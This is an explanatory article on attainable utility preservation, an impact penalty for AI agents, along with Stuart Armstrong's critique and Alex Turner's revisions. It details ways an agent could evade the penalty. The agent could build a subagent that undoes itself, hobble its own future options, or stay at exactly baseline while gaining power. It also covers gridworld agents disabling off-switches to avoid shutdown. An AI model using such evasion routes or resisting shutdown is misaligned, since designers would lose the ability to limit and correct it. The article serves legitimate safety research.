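# Attainable utility preservation for superhuman agents and Stuart Armstrong's subagent critique

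## Attainable utility and the penalty for changing it

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting an artificial agent's effects on its surroundings while it carries out a task. The agent earns reward for the task and pays a penalty when its actions change how well it could achieve other goals. Alex Turner introduced the method in 2018, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and hoped that it might eventually restrain agents far more capable than any human. In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, challenged that hope in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, arguing that a capable agent could evade the penalty by building a second agent, and Turner proposed a new penalty on the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Both researchers take the notion of attainable utility for granted.

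### Reward, discounting and attainable utility

The method comes from reinforcement learning, where a reward function represents a goal. The function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1.

Suppose a woman at home wants a coffee that is worth 10 to her once she has it. The café is a three-minute walk away, each time step lasts one minute, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If she walks straight there, the coffee is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to her now. No plan does better, so 7.3 is her attainable utility for coffee. V*_R(s) denotes attainable utility, the discounted reward R that an agent could expect to collect from state s if it acted optimally for R.

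A related quantity, Q*_R(s,a), is the value for R when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally for R from then on. If the woman spends a minute on the sofa and then sets out, the value is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. If she spends that minute walking the wrong way, it is about 5.9, because she has to walk back. If she throws her only money down a drain, it is zero.

None of these numbers depends on whether she goes for coffee. A committed tea drinker in the same house, with the same money and walking speed, could get the coffee just as fast. Attainable utility measures what an agent could do, so a designer can compute it for goals the agent will never pursue.

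### What a task reward leaves out

A reward function for a task usually covers little besides the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot whose goal is to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot breaks it to save time. Forbidding irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty, which the agent can weigh against the reward for the task.

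Listing every object the agent should not break, such as a vase, does not work either. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers can write the task part fairly easily, because they had the task in mind when they built the agent, but the environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is.

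More capable agents raise a second worry, that they may gain power in order to achieve their goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to raise its chance of finding a proof. The same reasoning applies beyond mathematics, because money, hardware and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Designers therefore want an agent that does its task without wrecking things along the way or gaining power over the people who might want to stop it.

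Turner's proposal relies on the fact that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a game played over several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward, watch the agent and correct any mistakes they notice. Correction only helps if the agent can still do the right thing afterwards. A factory robot that has smashed the equipment cannot make the right widgets, even with better instructions. The designers do not know the correct goal in advance, but smashing the equipment also ruins the robot's ability to achieve many other goals, so a penalty on changes in its ability to achieve an arbitrary selection of them should apply to this damage too.

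The penalty measures the robot's abilities, even though people are the ones who lose the vase. Turner gave a practical reason for this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Designers know what actions the robot can take, but nobody knows how to write down the actions a human can take. He added that if the robot stays able to do the right thing, and people stay able to correct it, there is a limit to how much they can lose. He granted that the robot's abilities and people's are only loosely related, since a robot's ability to get something done need not match a person's.

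### The auxiliary-reward penalty

The penalty needs an auxiliary reward, a reward function that serves only for measurement and that the agent never tries to collect. For each action a that it considers in state s, the agent works out how much auxiliary reward it could attain after taking a, and how much it could attain after doing nothing for one step. The symbol for doing nothing is ∅. The penalty is then

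λ · |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

where both Q* values refer to the auxiliary reward. Dividing by Q*(s,∅) turns the change into a proportion, so that it does not matter whether the auxiliary reward runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily the result counts against the task reward.

Suppose the agent could attain 10 after waiting and 7 after acting, and λ is 1. The change is 3, so the penalty is 3/10, or 0.3. If the action also brings a task reward of 1, the agent's net reward is 0.7. If λ were 4, the penalty would be 1.2, which is more than the task reward. When there are several auxiliary rewards, the agent adds up the changes and divides the total by the sum of the values it could attain after waiting.

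The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses, so an action that raised the attainable figure from 10 to 13 would also incur a penalty of 0.3. Turner and his co-authors penalized gains with shutdown in mind, even though people would usually welcome a more capable helper. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding leaves it able to achieve many goals that it could not achieve while switched off, so its attainable utilities go up compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

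### Two baselines

"Compared with doing nothing" can mean two things. Under the inaction baseline, the agent compares the current state with the state that would exist if it had never acted. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which the formula above uses, it compares the result of an action with the result of doing nothing for that one step, both starting from the current state.

Krakovna and her co-authors illustrate a problem with the inaction baseline using an agent that earns reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only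 once, when it lifts the vase. After that, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing, so breaking it would bring a new penalty.

Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because a is ∅ and the formula subtracts Q*(s,∅) from itself. This holds in every state, however the agent got there and whatever it has left running. Turner and colleagues count this in the baseline's favour. But it also means that the agent's earlier changes to the world don't count towards the current penalty, because each new comparison starts from the world as the agent has already changed it.

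Even modest robots can have this problem. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent on its way to the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent shuts the door behind it. With the door open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no credit for shutting the door. Their other example is a car on a highway, where doing nothing leads to a crash. They conclude that neither baseline distinguishes the offsetting people want (shutting the door) from the kind they don't (returning the vase to the belt).

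Delayed effects cause a further difficulty. *Conservative Agency* works through a case in which the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the agent stays on. Under the formula, disabling the switch at once changes the attainable auxiliary value by only 1, although it should count as an enormous change. This is because the formula compares it with waiting one step and then acting optimally for the auxiliary reward, which means disabling the switch then. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's experimental discount factor of 0.996. The remedy is a longer comparison, known as a rollout, in which the agent compares acting and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time.

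### Early tests

The 2019 paper tried all this in five gridworlds, tiny game levels in which an agent moves between squares. Each level offered one tempting mistake:

- wedging a crate into a corner for good
- bumping into a pacing human
- disabling an off-switch
- putting a rescued vase back on its belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a human

The team drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, so they carried no information about crates or humans, and set λ to 0.67. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty made the first three mistakes. An AUP agent that could plan nine steps ahead avoided all five. When the team changed one part of the design at a time, some mistakes returned. The agent disabled the off-switch without the longer comparison or with a penalty on losses only, and it returned the vase to the belt with the inaction baseline. In the crate level, five random auxiliary rewards were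 enough.

SafeLife, a suite of games built on Conway's Game of Life, was a harder test. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and SafeLife's levels have billions of possible states, whereas the gridworlds had dozens. In the 2020 conference paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli rewarded agents for building or clearing certain patterns and separately scored how much they disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward. The agent had a single auxiliary reward. A small neural network, trained on frames from random exploration, produced this reward by compressing each observation to one number. The formula also omitted the division by Q*(s,∅).

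The experiments compared the AUP agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty. On the four tasks, the AUP agent caused 27.8%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the unpenalised agent's side effects. It usually gave up little reward. It earned 11% more than the unpenalised agent on the task with the 39% figure, but less on the task with the 63% figure. An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on two of the tasks but earned less reward on both. As the team raised the penalty weight λ, the AUP agent grew more cautious and finally stopped moving.

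These results are good, and somewhat surprising, for a side-effect penalty that made no reference to green cells, but they have no bearing on superhuman agents. The best gridworld agent looked nine steps ahead in a level with a handful of objects, and the SafeLife agent used learned estimates of Q* in a game where it could create or destroy cells and push crates. Neither could have understood the penalty as an obstacle, let alone built something to get around it. Turner made a similar distinction in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post from February 2020, where he was optimistic about avoiding side effects for "infra-human AI". In a note added in 2021, he expected problems even for such AI when the effects occur far from the agent.

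### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Nobody could run the experiment with superhuman agents, so the case had to rest on an argument. Turner's argument starts from his claim in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that the optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes, because such goals give the agent an incentive to seek power. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if pursuing it optimally would not mean doing what people want. Turner defines a catastrophe as the destruction of people's ability to get what they want, and power as the ability to achieve goals in general.

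The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-run prospects stay reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if doing so helps with its own goal. Turner illustrates the conflict with two agents that each get reward for drinking coffee. They compete even though their reward functions are identical, because each wants the coffee for itself. Most goals require resources, so an agent that accumulates enough of them ends up taking them from someone else.

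Turner infers from this that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, designers can prevent the worst outcomes without first working out what people value, which is the hardest part of most other approaches.

Turner lists exceptions to this inference: a reward function that values harm for its own sake, or an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war without wanting to. He also considers one agent at a time and sets aside what happens when many people deploy such agents. A reader pointed out in the comments that the statement relies heavily on the words "tend to" and that nobody has made it precise. Turner and others later proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power, but what those theorems imply about real AI systems is disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much they add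 to the case for existential risk.

Even if the conjecture holds, it supports the idea of doing the task without gaining power, and the auxiliary-reward penalty is one attempt to formalize that idea. The idea doesn't settle which auxiliary rewards to use, which baseline, or how long a comparison. Turner was explicit that AUP supplied the right concept but that design choices remained. An agent might therefore gain power in the ordinary sense while the formula measures almost no change, which would count against the formula but not the idea. The off-switch level was a small example. An agent that disables its own off-switch has clearly gained power over its designers, but the one-step formula put the change at 1 when it should have been 250. A longer comparison fixed the error, though in a level with only about 19 states.

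## Stuart Armstrong's argument that a subagent escapes the penalty

A subagent is an agent that another agent builds. Armstrong calls the original agent A and the subagent SA. The auxiliary-reward penalty measures only what A could achieve, so SA's abilities affect the penalty only if they change what A could achieve.

Turner had already addressed this in his first post on the method, published in 2018 under the name TurnTrout. He argued that building a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being that successor, because the penalty does not depend on who is to blame. Several readers doubted this in the comments. One described a very powerful agent H that would pursue the task but would switch to an auxiliary goal if the first agent "asked nicely". The first agent would never ask, but because it could, it would still be able to achieve that goal. Another reader imagined a sub-agent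 that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. Turner's post proposed a safeguard called intent verification, an extra penalty on any action that does not make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. He expected that an agent hiding its impact would need to take some of these actions.

The formula in *Conservative Agency* doesn't include this safeguard. In his early 2020 sequence of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong showed in detail how an agent could get around the penalty.

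### The corridor with teleporters

The clearest example is in a post that Armstrong later made an *Appendix* to the illustrated one. Robot A is in a very long corridor and gets a task reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the top wall contain glowing squares. A robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage that, the designers add an auxiliary reward R that gives Ω for reaching a red button. The red button is not connected to the corridor, so only a teleporting robot can reach it.

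If A is k steps from the nearest teleporter, its best plan for R is to walk there and then teleport, which takes k + 1 turns, so its attainable utility is V*_R = Ωγ^(k+1). With Ω = 100, γ = 0.9 and k = 2, this is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. A step away from the teleporter lowers it to 65.61, for a penalty of 7.29, and a step closer raises it to 81, for a penalty of 8.1. (Armstrong leaves out the division that turns changes into proportions, which makes no difference here.) Both penalties exceed the task reward of 1, so A zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two steps from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without ever becoming powerful.

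Now suppose A can reach some robot parts and assembles SA on a neighbouring square. While A builds, it is still two steps from a teleporter, and walking to it is still A's fastest way to the red button, so V*_R stays at 72.9 and the penalty at zero. Once SA is running, A stands still for ever. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, whatever SA does. SA walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

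A gains from this whenever the walk takes over three turns longer than the assembly, because SA needs two turns to reach the teleporter and one to jump. If the walk takes 40 turns and the assembly 10, the task is worth about 0.25 (0.9^13) with SA and about 0.015 without it. A reader asked whether A itself had to be on the button to get the reward. Armstrong replied that any robot would do, and that if A did have to be there, SA could carry it.

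A doesn't have to stay idle. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, SA can take A apart, since a dismantled robot has gained no ability. If losses count too, SA can first commit to teleporting to the red button within two turns of a request from A. If making the request takes one turn, A's attainable utility is still 100 × 0.9³, although A never makes the request.

### The general construction

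The corridor was built to make the trick easy, but Armstrong also gave a general version. He first supposes that A can build SA in a single action, which separates the effect of having a subagent from the effect of assembling one. He then makes four assumptions:

- A can make its policy visible to SA.
- SA can dismantle itself, which returns the world to the state it would have been in without SA.
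- SA has some way of pursuing the task that yields no more of any auxiliary reward R than A could have obtained by waiting one turn and then maximizing R.
- A can fix SA's behaviour for the next turn: if A starts to maximize an auxiliary reward, SA dismantles itself, and otherwise SA pursues the task.

Q*_R(s, build) assumes that A acts optimally for R once SA exists. In that case SA would dismantle itself, and A would be where it would have been after waiting. So

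Q*_R(s, build) = Q*_R(s, ∅)

for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty for building SA is zero. In fact A never starts to maximize R. It does nothing, and SA gets on with the task. The third assumption is needed because, if SA left to itself would produce a great deal of R, A's best plan for R would be to leave it running, and Q*_R(s, build) would go up.

Adding more auxiliary rewards does little to block this, because SA can see which one A has begun to pursue and so only has to get one value right at a time. SA also doesn't have to literally dismantle itself. It could do anything from helping A to obstructing A as much as it can, and Armstrong thought it would be surprising if nothing in between left A exactly as well off as if SA did not exist.

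A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* objected to the first assumption. SA's behaviour depends on whether A is acting optimally for R, but what is optimal for R depends on how SA will behave, so the definition looks circular. Armstrong answered that A wrote SA's program and can predict its reactions, and that A could let SA read its mind. The commenter replied that mind-reading breaks the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its environment, and that nobody could yet reason formally about such cases. Armstrong then gave a simpler answer, which does not require SA to understand anything about A's policy. A can program SA to get out of the way if A starts moving, which makes moving towards the red button A's best plan for R. This removes the circularity in the gridworld, and an agreed signal could remove it elsewhere.

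Another commenter asked why SA's commitments would constrain it only mildly, suggesting that A would incur a large penalty for building SA if SA were going to weaken A later. Armstrong first replied that SA has the same goal as A, including a penalty that still refers to A's abilities, so SA can strengthen or weaken A as needed while becoming powerful itself. He later pointed to the general construction, where A has to bind SA only for its first action. After that, A does nothing and the one-step comparison is always zero.

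The same commenter raised a harder objection, that A's attainable utilities might depend mainly on which subagents it could build. If A could build only a few, and a specialist in one auxiliary reward were easier to build than a generalist, using up the opportunity on a powerful generalist might lower A's attainable utility for every auxiliary reward. The general construction avoids this by assuming that SA can put everything back. Where it can't, SA has to make up the loss another way, and Armstrong acknowledged that SA would have to compensate A for the resources used to build SA.

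### Assembling the subagent

Armstrong considered the assembly of SA the part of his argument most open to criticism. A real machine takes many steps to build, and any of them could trigger the penalty. A nearly finished robot that A can still reprogram is useful for almost any goal, so it would raise A's attainable utilities. His solution is to set SA's policy first and build the machine around it. In the gridworld, A assembles SA without legs, hardwires a program that makes it do nothing for its first two turns, and only then attaches the legs, so A never has a mobile robot that it could send to the red button.

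Nobody has proven that an agent could do the same with a real machine. Armstrong argued that nobody had shown it to be impossible either, so we should expect a superintelligent agent to find a way in most situations. The lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence by itself. His better argument is that the penalty for building SA does not have to be zero. Almost anything useful that A does will incur some penalty, and designers have to set the penalty weight low enough for A to do something. Building SA then only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the job directly.

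### Longer comparisons

The argument so far uses a comparison that looks one step ahead. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, a reader objected that such a penalty misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents, and that the case with rollouts was the one worth studying. In a rollout, A waits after building SA, just as it does in reality, so SA can't behave well in the rollout and differently in reality. If SA will collect an auxiliary reward, the rollout will include it. The reader added that designers could choose auxiliary rewards that any subagent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before SA existed.

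Armstrong accepted much of this, and he corrected his first treatment of rollouts after another reader, Gurkenglas, found a flaw in it. He replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when A builds SA. SA then can't press the red button, but it can still learn to teleport. He also said that if every subagent triggers an auxiliary reward, the penalty for building SA would still have to be larger than the penalty for doing the task some other way.

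### What the inaction baseline still limits

Under the inaction baseline, standing idle no longer brings the penalty to zero, because what A has already built still counts. In Armstrong's second gridworld, A starts 8 moves from a red button, which now gives a reward of 1 to the first robot to reach it. With γ = 0.9, A's baseline attainable utility is therefore 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Suppose first that the penalty counts only gains in attainable utility. A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 turns but passes close to the red one, so A can't use it without a penalty. A has to take a winding route of 28 turns instead, which reduces the value of the task from 0.39 to 0.05. SA can use the short corridor, because even when SA is one move from the red button, A is still 8 moves away and A's attainable utility remains 0.43. Building SA is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

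This works only if A gives up control of SA. If A could shout "go south!" and SA would obey, then A could get the button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9.

To make this general, Armstrong defines excess power, the amount by which attainable utility for R exceeds its baseline value b. Write v(π_A, π_SA) for the amount of R to expect from the current state when A follows policy π_A and SA follows policy π_SA. SA's program, σ, determines how it responds to each policy of A. The excess power of A alone is

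P_A = max over π_A of v(π_A, σ(π_A)) − b

and the excess power of the pair is

P_pair = max over π_A and π_SA of v(π_A, π_SA) − b.

P_A takes SA's program as given, whereas P_pair measures what the two could do if both wanted R. P_pair is therefore at least as large as P_A. With SA beside the red button, P_A is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and P_pair is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47.

A penalty on losses is −min(0, P), which applies when excess power is negative. Since P_pair is never below P_A, the pair's loss can never be larger than A's, and a penalty that keeps A from losing power does the same for the pair. A penalty on gains is max(0, P), and here the inequality works against the designers, because P_pair can be very large while P_A is zero. Only a weaker limit remains. P_A is a maximum over all of A's policies, including the one A actually follows, so

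v(actual π_A, σ(actual π_A)) − b ≤ P_A.

If A keeps P_A at zero, the pair can't actually collect more R than the baseline value, though they may become able to collect far more. When Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, SA can no longer take that corridor without a penalty, because A's best plan for collecting R would be to wait for SA to step on the button.

Designers would like to penalize P_pair directly, but they would first have to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong illustrates this difficulty with a boulder that A sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and he doubts that the question makes any more sense for a robot whose program prevents it from turning.

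The penalty on losses does constrain A somewhat. In a variant where A is 15 moves from the red button and has the only pair of legs, giving them to an independent SA cuts A's attainable utility from 0.9^15, about 0.21, to zero. Sending SA to press the red button doesn't help, because the button gives a reward only once. To avoid the penalty, A has to build an SA that follows A's orders.

The actual AUP penalty counts both gains and losses, so A needs an SA that obeys it, but not well enough to produce a gain. If the baseline is 8 moves, SA can stay within 8 squares of the red button and take exactly 8 turns to get there when ordered. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. He expected an intelligent agent to manage the same balance for a large set of auxiliary rewards, since a human had done so in small examples. But his examples have one auxiliary reward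 each, and controlling thousands precisely at once would be much harder for SA.

### Comparison with other penalties

Armstrong applied the same analysis to two other proposals. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than under the baseline. "Twenty billion questions", from Armstrong's earlier work, tracks a huge number of facts about the world and penalizes differences in their expected values from the baseline. This penalty does not refer to the agent's abilities, so it is the same whether A or SA causes a change.

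| Penalty | Can A build SA without a penalty? | Does SA neutralize it under the inaction baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

The last column is the same for all three because A can always do nothing once SA exists. The other results depend on what each penalty is for. Building SA is easy under the first two because neither penalizes a powerful machine that has not yet changed anything else. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline still works after A builds SA because it penalizes only losses. Attainable utility preservation also still limits losses, but Armstrong thought the result damaged it more because it was meant to stop agents from gaining power.

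### Restricting one's own future actions

Near the end of the illustrated post, Armstrong describes an "ultimate" subagent, SA, which carries the original agent, A, around in a box. SA has promised to obey A's orders in circumstances that will never arise, and A never says anything. In effect, SA is the original agent with fewer restrictions.

The trick doesn't strictly require a second agent. Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can restrict its own future actions to evade a penalty defined by what it could do in future. In the second gridworld, A could lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking. It could then walk down the short corridor, past the red button, without becoming any more able to press it. This simple version defeats only a penalty on gains, because a two-sided penalty would also count A's loss of access to the red button. To get past a two-sided penalty,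 A needs a restriction that keeps its attainable utility at exactly the baseline level, and a subagent that responds to A's behaviour can provide one.

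## Alex Turner's revision: penalising an agent for getting better at its own goal

Turner published his revised penalty on 27 February 2020, as a sequel to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. He assumed an agent that can instantly work out optimal policies and attainable utilities, and asked how it would behave under the original formula.

He tried the formula with survival as the auxiliary reward, which is 1 for each step that the agent is active and 0 otherwise. This is a fairly good proxy for power, since an agent with plenty of resources and control over its surroundings is hard to switch off. With a week-long rollout, the formula seems to penalize all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios, and the designers don't have to supply any information about human values.

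Turner then found a way around it. The agent could build a machine that looks for signs that the agent is maximizing survival and, if it finds them, limits the agent to its earlier survival prospects. The agent never maximizes survival, so the machine never intervenes. The agent's attainable utility for survival stays the same while it becomes far better at its own goal. Armstrong's subagent works in much the same way. Turner wasn't surprised, because an agent that searches hard for plans that help with its goal without raising a formal measure of power may well find plans that raise its power but not the measure.

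### Using the agent's own reward

His remedy was to drop the separate auxiliary reward and use the task reward R instead. He numbered the original formula equation 1, so the new penalty is equation 2:

λ · |Q*_R(s,a) − Q*_R(s,∅)| / Q*_R(s,∅)

An agent seeks power because power helps it get more R. It can fool a measurement of survival because survival isn't its goal, but it can't gain power that is useful to it without getting better at getting R, which is what the revision penalises. Turner expected this penalty to rule out Armstrong's subagents too, but Armstrong disagreed.

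There is an obvious objection. The agent doesn't maximize R. It maximizes R minus the penalty, which Turner calls R_AUP, so perhaps its ability to collect R_AUP could shoot up while its ability to collect R stayed the same. Turner answered with a bound that holds in every state:

V*_R(s) ≥ V*_AUP(s)

Here V*_AUP(s) is the attainable utility for R_AUP. The penalty is never negative, so any course of action collects at least as much R as R_AUP, and V*_R(s) is therefore at least as large as V*_AUP(s). Turner inferred that designers can keep the agent from becoming more able to collect R_AUP, which it actually maximizes, by holding down V*_R. They know R because they wrote it. In a footnote he conceded that V*_AUP could still rise as far as V*_R, but he didn't think this was a big problem.

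### A factory with four options

An example shows what equation 2 does and why Turner kept changing it. An agent with γ = 0.9 runs a factory and has four options at each step. Waiting earns nothing and changes nothing. Working earns 1 and leaves the factory as it was. Expanding earns nothing now but leads to a larger factory, where work earns 8 per step. Scrapping the factory earns 5 once and leaves nothing of value.

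Working for ever in the larger factory is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. The best plan is to expand at once, so V*_R(s) = 0.9 × 80 = 72. Working for ever in the small factory is worth only 10.

| Action | Reward now | V*_R of the next state | Q*_R(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 72 | 64.8 |
| Work | 1 | 72 | 65.8 |
| Expand | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Scrap | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Expansion represents gaining power, and steady work represents doing the job with what the agent already has. Designers would like some value of λ at which the agent works steadily without expanding.

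Under Equation 2, no value of λ makes the agent prefer steady work. Each step of work incurs a penalty of λ/64.8, because the penalty counts the reward of 1 that the agent has just earned. Steady work is therefore worth 10 − 0.154λ in total. Expanding incurs a penalty of 7.2λ/64.8, or 0.111λ, and so does each later step of work in the larger factory, so that plan is worth 72 − 1.11λ. Both totals reach zero at λ = 64.8. The agent expands if λ is below that value and does nothing if λ is above it.

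### Ignoring the immediate reward

Turner identified this fault in general terms: equation 2 penalizes the agent for all of its additional reward, when the aim was to penalize only gains in power. Equation 3 leaves out the immediate reward and compares the states that the two actions lead to. Write s_a for the state after action a and s_∅ for the state after waiting (if the outcome is uncertain, the equation uses expected values):

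λ · |V*_R(s_a) − V*_R(s_∅)| / Q*_R(s,∅)

Working now has no penalty, because the factory is worth 72 afterwards whether or not the agent works. Expanding is penalised by 8λ/64.8, or about 0.123λ, but only once, because working in the larger factory has no penalty either. The agent prefers steady work to expansion when 10 > 72 − 0.123λ, or when λ is above about 502.

### Changing the denominator

The next change concerns agents that are already very powerful. Suppose 1 is the most an agent could attain. Turner thought the step from 0.5 to 0.9 involves much less power than the step from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent might manage the first by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but the second probably means taking power from people. He also drew on the debate about confining a superintelligent AI to a "box". If such an AI could get out whenever it liked, the box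 would barely lower its attainable utility. For such an agent, even dangerous actions produce small changes in V*_R, and equation 3 shrinks them further by dividing by Q*_R(s,∅), which grows with the agent's power.

Equation 4 divides by what the agent loses if it waits for one step:

λ · |V*_R(s_a) − V*_R(s_∅)| / (V*_R(s) − Q*_R(s,∅))

If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

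Suppose an agent's best action earns nothing now and leads to a state worth 0.99, while waiting leads to a state worth 0.98. Under equation 3, the penalty is 0.01λ/0.882, or about 0.011λ. Under equation 4, the denominator is 0.891 − 0.882 = 0.009, so the penalty rises to 1.11λ. The change also helps when a one-step comparison shows almost no difference between preventing shutdown now and a moment later, because the new denominator is just as small, so the penalty doesn't vanish.

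In the factory, the denominator falls from 64.8 to 7.2 and every penalty becomes nine times as large.

A commenter pointed out that if the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large and the penalty for lesser gains in power becomes small. Suppose the factory receives a merger offer that lapses after one step and would lead to a state worth 200. V*_R(s) is now 180, the denominator is 115.2, and the penalty for ordinary expansion drops from 1.11λ to 0.07λ. With λ at 200, the agent would refuse the merger but expand, whereas without the offer it would have kept working. The commenter worried that an agent might arrange such situations deliberately, for instance by giving up its chance to colonize distant galaxies in order to reduce the penalty for taking control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that designers could limit the problem by keeping rewards between 0 and 1,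 and that experiments could test for strange incentives of this kind. He admitted that the denominator was the one change that didn't follow directly from his basic idea.

### Penalizing only increases

Equation 4 still penalizes losses, so scrapping the factory costs 72/7.2, or 10λ. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner had relied on the penalty on losses to prevent side effects. With R in place of an auxiliary reward, he saw no reason to keep it. The agent wants R anyway. A cautious policy will often leave it less able to collect R than an optimal one would, and designers don't want to discourage that, or to penalize the agent for using up an opportunity that comes only once. Equation 5, the final version, is the own-reward penalty:

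λ · max(V*_R(s_a) − V*_R(s_∅), 0) / (V*_R(s) − Q*_R(s,∅))

| Penalty | Work | Expand | Scrap | As λ rises, the agent stops expanding at | and instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 2 | 0.015λ | 0.111λ | 0.92λ | 64.8 | does nothing |
| Equation 3 | 0 | 0.123λ | 1.11λ | 502 | works |
| Equation 4 | 0 | 1.11λ | 10λ | 56 | works |
| Equation 5 | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 | 56 | works |

Turner remarked that the penalty in equation 5 is generally no more than λ. With discounting, the limit is λ/γ for any action whose immediate reward is at least as large as that of waiting, which is why the penalty for expansion is 1.11λ.

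In this example, the bound on V*_AUP is far above its actual value. With λ at 100, the agent's best plan is steady work, so V*_AUP(s) is 10 while V*_R(s) is 72. The agent can't get more than 72, but it could gain up to 62 by finding a way to expand without triggering the penalty. Turner's footnote covers this gap, which seems to deserve more attention than he gave it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that exempting immediate reward from the penalty is safe only if the agent would be safe when maximizing R myopically, considering only the current step. Suppose scrapping the factory gave a reward of 15 instead of 5. With λ at 100, the agent would scrap it, because 15 is more than the 10 from steady work and equation 5 doesn't penalize the reward or the loss. Equations 3 and 4 would have prevented this. Turner added Hubinger's caveat to the post.

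Turner thought the only arbitrary choice left was which action counts as doing nothing. He believed a randomly selected action would work, as long as it didn't systematically improve the agent's ability to get R.

### The off-switch test

Turner ran one check on equation 5, in the off-switch level from the earlier gridworld experiments, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square.

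With the one-step auxiliary-reward penalty, the agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1. Its only sizeable penalty, about λ, comes when it reaches the goal, because ending the level removes its ability to attain the auxiliary rewards. Finishing is therefore worthwhile as long as 1 − λ isn't negative. The equation 5 agent resists shutdown only when λ is at most 0.125. It is penalised for following the optimal route before the level ends, but finishing adds no penalty.

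So a much smaller λ is enough to make the agent accept shutdown, mainly because the penalty grows with the length of the route. When γ is close to 1, each unrewarded step along the fastest route adds a penalty of about λ, so eight such steps cancel a reward of 1 when λ is 0.125. A harmless walk of the same length would incur the same penalty as a route that disables the switch. Turner called the test a sanity check and left open whether, in richer environments, equation 5 encourages the mild policies he wanted.

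### Setting the penalty weight

Designers still have to choose λ without knowing which value is safe. Turner's plan was to start with a very high λ, at which the agent does little or nothing, and to lower it slowly until the agent does something useful enough. The danger is that, as λ falls, the agent will choose a catastrophic plan before it chooses a useful one.

Two days before the revision, Turner had posted a set of theorems about this procedure. When one plan has a higher return and a higher total penalty than another, the agent switches to the first plan once λ falls below the extra return divided by the extra penalty, where the penalty is measured before multiplying by λ. In the factory example, this threshold is 62/1.11, or about 56.

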